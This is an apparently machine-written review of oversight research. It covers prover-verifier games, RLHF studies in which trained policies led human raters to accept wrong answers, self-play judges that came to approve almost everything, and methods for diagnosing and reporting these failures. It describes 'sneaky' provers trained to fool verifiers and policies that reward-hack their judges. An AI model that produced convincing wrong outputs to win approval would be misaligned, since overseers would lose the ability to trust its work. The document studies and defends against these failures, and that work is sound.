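Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found that training for correctness alone can make outputs harder for people to check. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions got longer because it worked each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. Raters with 45 seconds per solution judged outputs from 3,000 and 7,000 training steps less accurately and more slowly than those from the starting model. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve.

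The paper gives human accuracy only in graphs. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. The training did not reward approval, so these outputs count as natural items under the definition used here.

The test itself may have caused part of the fall. A long solution is hard to finish in 45 seconds, and raters were instructed to guess if time ran out. They were also instructed to judge the whole solution, while the gold label depended only on the final answer. A rater who rejected an unintelligible solution with the right answer was arguably following instructions, but the rejection counted as a mistake.

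To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the large model as the prover in a version of the game that Anil and colleagues had designed. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. In each round, they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then trained the prover to write solutions that the verifier would score highly. The prover had two roles, set by its prompt. In the helpful role it earned rewards for convincing correct solutions, and in the sneaky role for convincing wrong ones. They trained the next verifier on examples of both kinds of solution.

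Each of these rounds restarted from the same initial models and carried over only the verifier's training examples, so the rounds are not successive checkpoints of one policy. Comparing them shows the effect of training against a better verifier, not of training for longer.

Seventy-five people took part in the main human test. Each saw a balanced, randomly assigned set of correct and wrong solutions, received no feedback and worked for at most four hours. The final data set had 15,983 judgments. It excluded four people whose accuracy was indistinguishable from chance, as well as problems on which a model's 128 samples were all correct or all wrong (about a third in each round).

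People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the last round, they did about as well as on the starting model's solutions, so the improvement made up for worse performance in the early rounds. The helpful prover solved far more problems than the starting model, though OpenAI puts its gain at only half the gain from training for correctness alone.

The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. People judged its solutions less accurately in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the raters may have learned or tired. Learning would have hidden some of the drop in accuracy, and tiredness could have caused all of it. Almost all of the sneaky prover's solutions were wrong by the end of its training, so raters who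 became more accepting over the month would also have scored worse.

The same pilot included a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether its solutions were right or wrong. This is the closest of the paper's designs to RLHF. Human accuracy did not differ significantly between this prover's three rounds, but this is weak evidence that nothing changed, because the pilot had ten raters and used the same fixed order.

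The raters answered only "true" or "false", so the study can't show whether they were more confident when they were right. Kirchner and colleagues also recorded how long raters took. Koriat's students were more confident in their faster answers, but response time is a poor substitute for stated confidence here because it also depends on the length of the solution.

With an AI judge, the study comes closer to a checkpoint test. Within each round, the verifier's average score for the sneaky prover's wrong solutions rose during training until it matched or exceeded the average for the helpful prover's correct ones. At that point an overseer could learn little from the scores about which solutions were correct. Later verifiers usually took more training steps to fool. A verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all three kinds of attack for 8,000 steps in every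 round after the first.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to make solutions easy to check without making them less accurate. They train a solver model solely to get the right answer. A translator model then rewrites the solver's solution for a small verifier while keeping its answer.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
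| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and its solutions generally became shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee suggest that the single prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its solution. They ran no experiments with people, so nobody knows whether the rewritten solutions are easier for human raters to judge. A rater test would need to focus on the 43% of answers that are wrong, since tidier presentation could make those more convincing too.

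### Reading and programming before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested human raters on outputs from before and after RLHF and recorded the raters' confidence, which the prover-verifier study did not do. They used only two checkpoints for each policy, so their results show a change but not how it developed during training.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on QuALITY, the reading task, with two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY stories, which Khan and colleagues had collected, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. They trained a separate coding model of the same size on APPS, a set of programming problems, and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human raters' verdicts, which was close to the 0.63 between two raters and higher than the gold label's 0.49.

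Thirty-five raters judged the reading answers and ten judged the programs. For each task, Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions. The outputs from before and after training were both correct on 100 of these and both wrong on another 100. On the other 50, only one was correct. They reweighted the results to estimate approval and error rates for the policies' usual outputs, but computed the false positive rate only on questions that both policies got wrong.

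| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The starting policy for reading has two false positive rates, 41.0% and 46.7%, because each comparison uses a different set of shared mistakes.

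Each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. If each output received one independent verdict, the 95% interval for each rise would be about ±13 points, which excludes zero in all three cases. The average rater's error rate also rose significantly each time, though the result for the ten programmers was only just significant (p = 0.049). That test accounts for differences between raters but not for the choice of questions.

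Raters didn't simply become more lenient. If the share of correct outputs, a, stays the same, the change in the hit rate is

(change in approval − change in error rate) / 2a

This change is close to zero for programming. For reading, where about half of the answers were correct, it is a rise of about 2 points under the general reward and a fall of about 10 under the task-specific one. Raters therefore accepted many more wrong outputs without accepting many more correct ones, so their discrimination fell. After training on the task-specific reward, raters misjudged more than half of the answers. Given the even mix, this means they accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, so d′ was negative.

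The raters did not put in less effort after training, either. They used the full three minutes for reading answers both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Raters' comments suggest that before training, the reading policy often made up irrelevant evidence or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its evidence was more plausible and its arguments more consistent. Wrong programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while wrong programs from the trained policy could pass every test the rater wrote. In one case, a program from the trained policy passed four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full suite, and the rater was certain it was correct.

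As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on the gold labels and had people rate the policies' outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. More of the outputs were correct, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the approval rewards. This supports the view that the choice of reward caused much of the harm.

The control is less convincing for reading than for programming. The gold reward for reading depended only on the chosen answer, so the policy was not rewarded for explaining it well, and raters often answered "unsure". Since that counts as a rejection, the lower false positive rate may reflect weak arguments more than raters' success in finding mistakes. On programs, raters became more confident and better calibrated, the opposite of what happened with mathematics solutions from policies trained only for correctness. Training on a gold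 reward can evidently make rating easier or harder, depending on the task and on what the reward leaves out.

### The confidence ratings

Wen and colleagues compare how raters used a five-point confidence scale on wrong outputs before and after training, and they describe the results as preliminary. On the reading task, raters accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence after training. On the programming task, most of the increase was at 75% confidence, perhaps because raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

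Given these results, an overseer who rechecks everything below complete certainty would let more of the wrong reading answers through unchecked but send most of the additional wrong programs to a second reviewer. The overseer can't work out the error rate among outputs the raters accepted with complete certainty, because the results don't show how many correct outputs the raters were certain about.

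For the same reason, the published figures can't be used to calculate a type-2 AUROC. Raters judge a wrong output correctly only when they reject it, so comparing their confidence in right and wrong verdicts on these outputs would mix the effect of being right with the effect of accepting or rejecting. Raters used the same scale for correct outputs, so anyone with the individual ratings could compute both the full measure and the one for acceptances alone.

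Even then, the bonus would make the ratings hard to interpret. It was not a proper scoring rule, and a programming rater with no idea of the answer could maximize their expected pay by claiming certainty. Many raters reported 75%, so not all of them followed this incentive, but it may have pushed some toward the top of the scale. On the reading task, raters earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 otherwise, so they had no financial reason to report lower confidence when they had doubts. The scheme was the same before and after training, so it can't easily explain the change in the ratings, but it may have hidden part of a change.

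### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that errors in the training setup may account for much of the result. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often standard training leads models to do so.

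They found that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, when the average story has about 5,000. They had GPT-4o check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that they didn't in 86% to 89% of cases. The reward models never saw the story. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Because the policy usually couldn't find the answer and its reward didn't depend on finding it, it could improve its score only by arguing more persuasively.

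The programming setup had milder problems. It cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, which is one of the things that misled the raters. The critics think these limits are less likely to explain most of the programming result.

They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. For the corrected run, they gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer model that could read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

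In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts.

The critics did not retrain with the task-specific reward or on the programming task, and they did not test any people. Their corrected policy still got 28% of its answers wrong. Those mistakes may be more convincing than the starting policy's, or fall on harder questions, so raters might accept a larger share of them. The false positive rate could then rise even though the policy is much more accurate overall.

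The original team replied that they had deliberately made the reward flawed to study what happens when supervision is flawed, and that they had neither told the policy to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They said they hid the story from the reward model to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long article. They added that widely used training software commonly cuts long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on the full length. They still call the deception unintended, though they concede that intention is a matter of degree.

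The comparison with hurried reviewers is only partly convincing. A reviewer with three minutes can search the story for a quote, as the raters in this study could, but the reward model could not check anything. In the earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges who couldn't read the story at least had a tool that marked genuine quotes. Regardless of what reviewers can see, a developer would normally want the policy to have enough of the story to answer the question. The reading experiment seems a poor guide to how much standard RLHF misleads people, and the programming experiment seems somewhat better.

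Other evidence suggests that training on approval can make a model's language more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the evaluator's top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The study used a different setup with its own reward, so its results don't depend on the disputed code. It measured how often such language appeared, but didn't test whether raters mistook wrong outputs for correct ones or how sure they were.

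The dispute leaves the human results largely intact. The raters could read the full story, the gold labels didn't depend on the training code, and nobody has challenged the raters' verdicts. Thirty-five people who were used to reading and answering questions accepted 65% to 70% of the trained policies' wrong answers, compared with 41% to 47% of the starting policy's wrong answers on the same questions. This is evidence about how raters perform when a policy argues persuasively for an answer but often has no way of knowing the right one. In this respect, the reading experiment resembles the tests with assigned wrong answers, except that the policy learned to persuade from a reward instead of being instructed to.

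Showing people outputs from the corrected run would separate the two questions. Testers could sample several answers to each question from both the starting policy and the corrected one, then have raters judge the mistakes that both make along with a matched set of correct answers. If raters also gave their confidence in each verdict, the results would show whether a policy that becomes more accurate under RLHF also makes its remaining mistakes harder to doubt. Before collecting ratings, testers should read a sample of the training inputs exactly as the policy and the reward model received them, and check how many of the questions a careful person could answer from those inputs alone.

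## Finding out why confidence stopped tracking accuracy

If raters' confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones on natural items but not on optimized ones, testers need to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. More time may help raters who ran out of it, but it may make raters who rely on a misleading cue surer of their mistakes.

### What each pattern suggests

The measures themselves narrow down the possible causes. The table compares optimized items with natural ones for the same raters.

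| Change from natural to optimized items | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and average confidence fall together, and the type-2 AUROC falls no further than d′ predicts | The items are harder and raters notice. Their metacognition is intact. | Send more verdicts for a second check |
| Accuracy falls, average confidence stays the same, and the type-2 AUROC holds | Raters are no longer calibrated, but their confidence still ranks right verdicts above wrong ones | Refit the calibration curve on optimized items |
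| The type-2 AUROC drops to about 0.5 | Confidence is uninformative | Stop using confidence to choose which verdicts to recheck |
| The type-2 AUROC drops below 0.5 | Confidence misleads | Check the gold labels, then look for the cue that raters trust |
| The false positive rate rises and the hit rate doesn't | Wrong outputs look better, or come from harder questions | Compare mistakes on the same questions |
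| The hit rate and the false positive rate rise together | Raters have lowered their criterion, or all outputs look better | Add natural items with a known acceptance rate |

Several of these patterns can occur together. Testers should be most careful when interpreting an AUROC below 0.5, because wrong gold labels can make confident, correct verdicts look like mistakes. They should also check acceptances and rejections separately.

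Average confidence is a better indicator of accuracy for people than for AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), groups of one person and two AI judges watched a debate and then discussed it. The researchers had given one AI judge a sound starting view and the other an erroneous one. The people became somewhat more accurate at each stage, and their confidence rose too. The AI judges with the erroneous view were at least 62 percentage points less accurate than those with the sound one, but the AI judges' average confidence stayed high throughout.

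### Has the criterion moved?

Verdicts alone can't show whether raters have become more lenient or the outputs look better. In signal detection theory, lowering the criterion by half a standard deviation has the same effect on the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect outputs as making every output look better by that amount.

Natural items can show whether raters' criterion has moved or the optimized outputs look better. If raters judge natural and optimized items in separate sessions, testers can randomly assign some extra natural items to each session. If raters accept more of these extra items in the optimized session, their criterion has moved. If they don't, the optimized outputs probably look better. When a test mixes all levels of optimization pressure in random order, raters can't adopt a different criterion for each level in advance. A feature of the output, such as a long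 explanation, may still make them more lenient.

An AI judge's criterion can shift a lot when its instructions change. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B judge programs under two prompts. Under a strict prompt, it accepted 10% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones. Under a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. It was a poor judge under both prompts, but a tester who saw only the false positive rate would have called it perfect under the strict one.

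An intervention can also appear to improve judgment when it has only moved the criterion. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), AI judges had to set out the evidence on both sides before labeling a claim. This prevented 17 unjustified one-sided verdicts from GPT-5.6 Terra, but it also added 11 false verdicts of "conflicting", raising the rate of such verdicts on one-sided evidence from 9% to 20%. *Jagged Judges* found that the response scale can matter too, since judges under pressure tended to shift in opposite directions on the same items depending on whether they used a two-way or a five-point scale. This is another reason to keep prompts and scales the same throughout a test.

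### Controls for the rival causes

| Possible cause | Control | Expected result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| The items are harder | Natural items matched for difficulty | The AUROC is equally low on the matched items |
| Raters lack time or evidence | More time, or the missing evidence | The AUROC recovers on optimized items |
| The outputs exploit a flaw peculiar to the raters who selected them | Held-out raters | Held-out raters do better |
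| The output steers the rater's thinking | The rater gives an answer of her own before seeing the output | The false positive rate falls and the hit rate holds |
| Raters don't know what to look for | Feedback over repeated sessions | The AUROC rises on new items |

Testers should apply each control to both natural and optimized items, with separate randomly chosen groups of raters. Suppose more time raises the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.66 on natural items and from 0.50 to 0.55 on optimized ones. The extra time helped raters, but the gap is still 0.11, so a lack of time doesn't explain it. Measuring the change in the gap as precisely as a single gap takes about twice as many verdicts in each condition.

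To match for difficulty, testers can have one group of raters judge a large pool of natural items, then select correct outputs with the same hit rate as the optimized ones and wrong outputs with the same false positive rate. The verdicts used in the comparison must come from a second group, because some items will have fooled the first by chance. If the AUROC is 0.51 on the matched items and 0.50 on the optimized ones, difficulty explains almost all of a fall from 0.61. But Koriat found that confidence can also be misleading on natural items that fool most people. A match therefore shows only that confidence is no worse a guide on optimized items than on equally hard natural ones, and overseers still can't rely on it for either.

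More time can raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to check GPT-4's answers, which they knew were usually but not always right. After searching online, people were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Testers should therefore check whether the AUROC recovers rather than whether raters feel more confident.

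The extra evidence also shouldn't include another model's opinion. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its overall judgment along with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem on 122 questions that an AI model was unsure about. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate when the model was right but didn't meaningfully help when it was wrong. This asymmetry didn't appear when people worked on smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. Testers can avoid the problem by giving raters the source text, a search tool or a way to run code.

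For the feedback control, all raters complete the same sessions, but only half learn the correct answers after each one. If only that half improves on new items, the outputs contained usable clues that raters hadn't learned to recognize. Testers should also check the hit rate, the share of correct outputs that raters accept, because it will fall if raters have only become more suspicious. Testing raters on outputs from a second policy should show whether they have learned general clues or only patterns specific to the first policy.

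Developers can give an AI judge feedback by revising its prompt after seeing its mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six rounds of revision for a judge that scored code quality. Four rounds of rewriting the scoring instructions brought no improvement. In the sixth, the judge had to explain its reasons before giving a score, and exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. The same prompt had reached 80% on the 15 repositories used for tuning. Those 15 were part of the full set, so agreement on the other 39 must have been about 41%. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because experts scored the 15 and another model scored the rest.

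### A worked diagnosis

Zhou's preprint tests AI judges rather than people, but it uses many of these controls to study a single failure. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several answers to each school mathematics problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. This is a form of self-play because the model supplies both the answers and the reward.

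To measure the effect, Zhou used a "hidden-anchor audit", which compares each final answer with a gold answer that appears in neither the prompts nor the reward. Zhou ran the audit on 1,319 test problems before and after self-play.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge approved | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Hit rate minus false positive rate | 0.31 | 0.06 |

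The first two rows average three training runs, and the other two come from one run. Adding the last two rows gives a hit rate of about 0.96 both before and after self-play, meaning the judge accepted nearly every correct answer throughout. Its d′ fell from about 1.4 to 0.5 because after self-play it also accepted nearly every wrong answer.

A more lenient judge can't explain this. Zhou had the original judge score both sets of answers to 128 of the problems, and its false positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Harder questions are also an unlikely cause, because the model made about as many mistakes as before. Longer wrong answers don't explain it either, since the ones the judge accepted were shorter on average after training.

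The next possibility is that the model had learned to exploit its own quirks as a judge. To test this, Zhou gave the same answers to held-out judges.

| Judge | False positive rate | Hit rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 to 0.57 | 0.27 to 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 to 0.92 | 0.21 to 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.17 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 0.44 to 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.09 |

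All of the judges got worse, though not in the same way. Llama's false positive rate rose by 9 points, but its hit rate also fell, from about 0.75 to 0.65. Zhou's term for the failure, a "shared blind spot", fits the panel only partly. The three judges unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, but judges this lenient would have unanimously accepted 47% even if their verdicts had been independent. Training a policy to satisfy the whole panel gave stronger evidence of a shared weakness. Qwen3-14B was not part of that reward, yet it went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%.

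To test whether training itself was the cause, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for matching the gold answer. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. In the corresponding run with the judge's reward, approval rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat.

Selection alone produced a similar failure on programming problems. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged its own work. Its approval exceeded accuracy by 0.20 for a program picked at random and by 0.59 for the one it rated best of the 16, although the share of correct programs hardly changed (27% to 29%).

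### Committing to an answer first

Zhou then tested whether seeing an answer steered the judge's reasoning. One prompt told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the proposed answer if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. A second prompt made the judge write down its own answer before comparing the two, and accept only a match. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the proposed answer throughout.

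With the first prompt, Qwen3-4B had a false positive rate of 71.9%, which means that it was not really solving each problem and comparing answers as the prompt asked. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on the same problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems without seeing any answer, so its false positive rate should have been at most about 7%.

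Commitment may not explain all of the improvement. In a later experiment, the judge that saw the answer could write only 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. A fair comparison would give both the same limit.

The limit also implies that answering first protects only a judge that can solve the task. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the best-of-16 gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

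A follow-up found the same weakness in a much stronger judge. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs for four small tasks and repeatedly kept those with the best scores from visible tests and from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Two tasks were too easy to show any effect. On a third, merging overlapping intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in another scored highly but failed hidden tests. The judge cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to solve the task first, no such programs appeared.

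On the fourth task, reading durations from text, having the judge solve the problem first increased the number of programs that scored highly but failed, from 37 to 50 in the first run and from 41 to 75 in the second. This happened because the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input. In one of the runs, the programs ended up passing two thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's solution.

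Gozel recommends asking a judge to solve the task several times before relying on this method. Neither Opus nor the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the duration task in three tries each, and this was the task on which answering first failed. On the interval task, Haiku succeeded three times and Opus only once, so price and size were poor guides to which model would succeed. Three tries are too few, however, because Opus's one success would hardly have predicted its perfect score on the interval task once it had to answer first. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, though the test materials are public.

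Few evaluation tools use this method by default. Gozel examined 24 standard judge setups in popular software. None required the judge to commit to an answer before seeing the output, and nine told it to reason step by step with the output in view.

### How far Zhou's diagnosis goes

Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is right only 20% of the time allows a gap of up to 0.8. When the policy could reason, it started out right on 84% of a related set of problems, and the gap after self-play was only 0.09. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so the small gap doesn't mean that it had improved much. The gap measures how far approval overstates quality, but testers need the false positive rate to assess the judge.

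Self-play doesn't always lead to this failure either. Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge in five runs. In three of them, approval rose by 16 to 21 points without any significant change in accuracy. In the other two, neither approval nor the false positive rate rose. A tester who trained only one policy could easily have missed the problem or assumed it was inevitable.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns confidence. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, but Zhou analyzed only whether the score reached 0.5. A judge that accepts almost everything may still give correct answers higher scores than wrong ones. Zhou reports that no fixed threshold in the tests separated the two, which suggests that the scores weren't much help. A type-2 AUROC calculated from the scores would show how well they distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Without it, the study is good evidence that self-play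 ruined the verdicts, but weaker evidence about the judge's confidence.

### Human raters who answer first

Asking people for their own answer first shows why they accepted a wrong output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement with an AI may just mean the person already held the same view. Some researchers therefore measure the switch fraction, which is how often people switch from their initial answer to the AI's.

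Suppose a rater judges 100 wrong outputs. In 40 cases her own answer was the same wrong one, and she accepts all 40. In the other 60 her answer differed, but she switches and accepts the output in 15, a switch fraction of 25%. Her false positive rate is 55%, but most of her mistakes come from not knowing the answer, so helping her resist persuasion would do little. Testers should also compute the switch fraction for correct outputs, since a rater who never changes her mind gains nothing from them.

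Experiments on whether answering first improves people's final judgments have had mixed results. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before following an AI's suggestion, in an experiment with 199 participants. With these methods, people accepted wrong suggestions less often than when they were only shown explanations.

The effect was smaller among experts. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnosis. The table covers findings on which experts usually agree.

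| | Results shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| False positive rate when the AI was wrong | 41% | 36% |

The false positive rates have standard errors of 3 and 4 points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Over all findings, accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others. Answering first didn't take longer, but it made people hard to persuade, and they revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they had disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely than the other group to want a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. An overseer who relies on raters to flag their doubts might therefore miss some useful warnings.

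In a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that it made no clear difference to diagnostic accuracy whether the AI or the clinician gave an opinion first. Their preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports average accuracy of 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did. Both groups did better than clinicians with traditional resources, who scored 75%.

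These studies used ordinary AI advice, so they can't show whether answering first protects people from outputs optimized for approval. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes recording an accountant's estimate and confidence before showing any AI output, but leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or entrenches the accountant's own mistake. Answering first is also impractical for some tasks. A reviewer with ten minutes to check a program may not have time to write her own, but she could write down what it should return for a few difficult inputs before she reads it.

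### Rechecking thresholds at every level of pressure

Whatever the cause of a failure, overseers can't assume that a confidence threshold set on natural items will remain safe. Suppose half of the outputs are correct and an overseer wants at most 10% of the automatically accepted outputs to be wrong. The rater's impressions of correct and wrong outputs each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and her confidence rises with the impression. On natural items, the average impression is 1.5 higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones. Optimization then makes the wrong outputs more convincing and leaves the correct ones unchanged.

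| Difference between the averages | Outputs accepted at the old threshold | Wrong outputs among them | Outputs accepted if the threshold is reset to keep errors at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (natural items) | 24% | 10% | 24% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 37% | Almost none |
| 0 | 44% | 50% | None |

At the old confidence threshold, more outputs pass without a second check as the error rate rises. An overseer who watched only the workload would think the system was becoming more efficient. Raising the threshold can keep errors at 10% for a while, but soon almost nothing passes, and confidence is no longer a practical way to choose which outputs to accept.

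To recheck a threshold, testers can draw a random sample of the verdicts above it at each level of pressure and have experts establish the gold labels. The sample must exclude verdicts below the threshold, because errors among them don't show whether it is safe. If the verdicts are independent and the true error rate is 10%, a sample of 100 will contain four or fewer mistakes only about 2% of the time, so finding that few is good evidence that the rate is below 10%. Overseers should repeat the check whenever developers train the policy further, change the judge's model or prompt, or select from more outputs.

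### What to report

A reader should be able to recompute the main results and judge whether another explanation fits them. A report should therefore state:

- where the questions came from, how the testers made the gold labels, and how many labels they rechecked at each level of pressure;
- the starting policy, the rater or stand-in that supplied the approval score, the value of n or the number of training steps, and the result of every training run, including those with no effect;
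- how the testers recruited, screened, paid and instructed the raters, and what time, evidence and tools they had;
- the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings and reasoning limit for each AI judge;
- the wording of the confidence question, every point on the scale, and how the testers scored "unsure";
- the main measure, the smallest change that would matter, and the rules for excluding data, with the date on which the testers fixed them and any later departures;
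- the controls they ran, including those that failed to explain the result;
- any financial interest in the outcome.

The report should also explain what happened to missing or unreadable verdicts. In one of Wahi's systems, a prompt change removed the judge's scoring instructions, and the judge stopped giving usable scores. The software replaced each missing score with a 3 out of 5. Because 3 was closer to the experts' average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. Zhou handled the problem better in a test on competition mathematics, where almost a third of the final answers were unreadable. Zhou reported a gap of 0.14 when unreadable and cut-off answers were excluded, and 0.09 when they were counted as rejections.

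The most useful data to publish is one row per verdict, with anonymous codes for the rater and question, the level of pressure, the gold label, the verdict and the confidence rating. If privacy rules prevent this, a table of counts for every combination of pressure, gold label, verdict and confidence is enough to calculate d′, the pooled type-2 AUROC and the calibration curve. The testers must still supply any intervals that account for raters and questions, because these can't be calculated from the table. Gozel published a record of every program along with the tests, so readers can check the effect of a bad test. Two hidden tests required behavior that the tasks hadn't specified, but when Gozel reran all the stored programs without those tests, the number of high-scoring failures didn't change.
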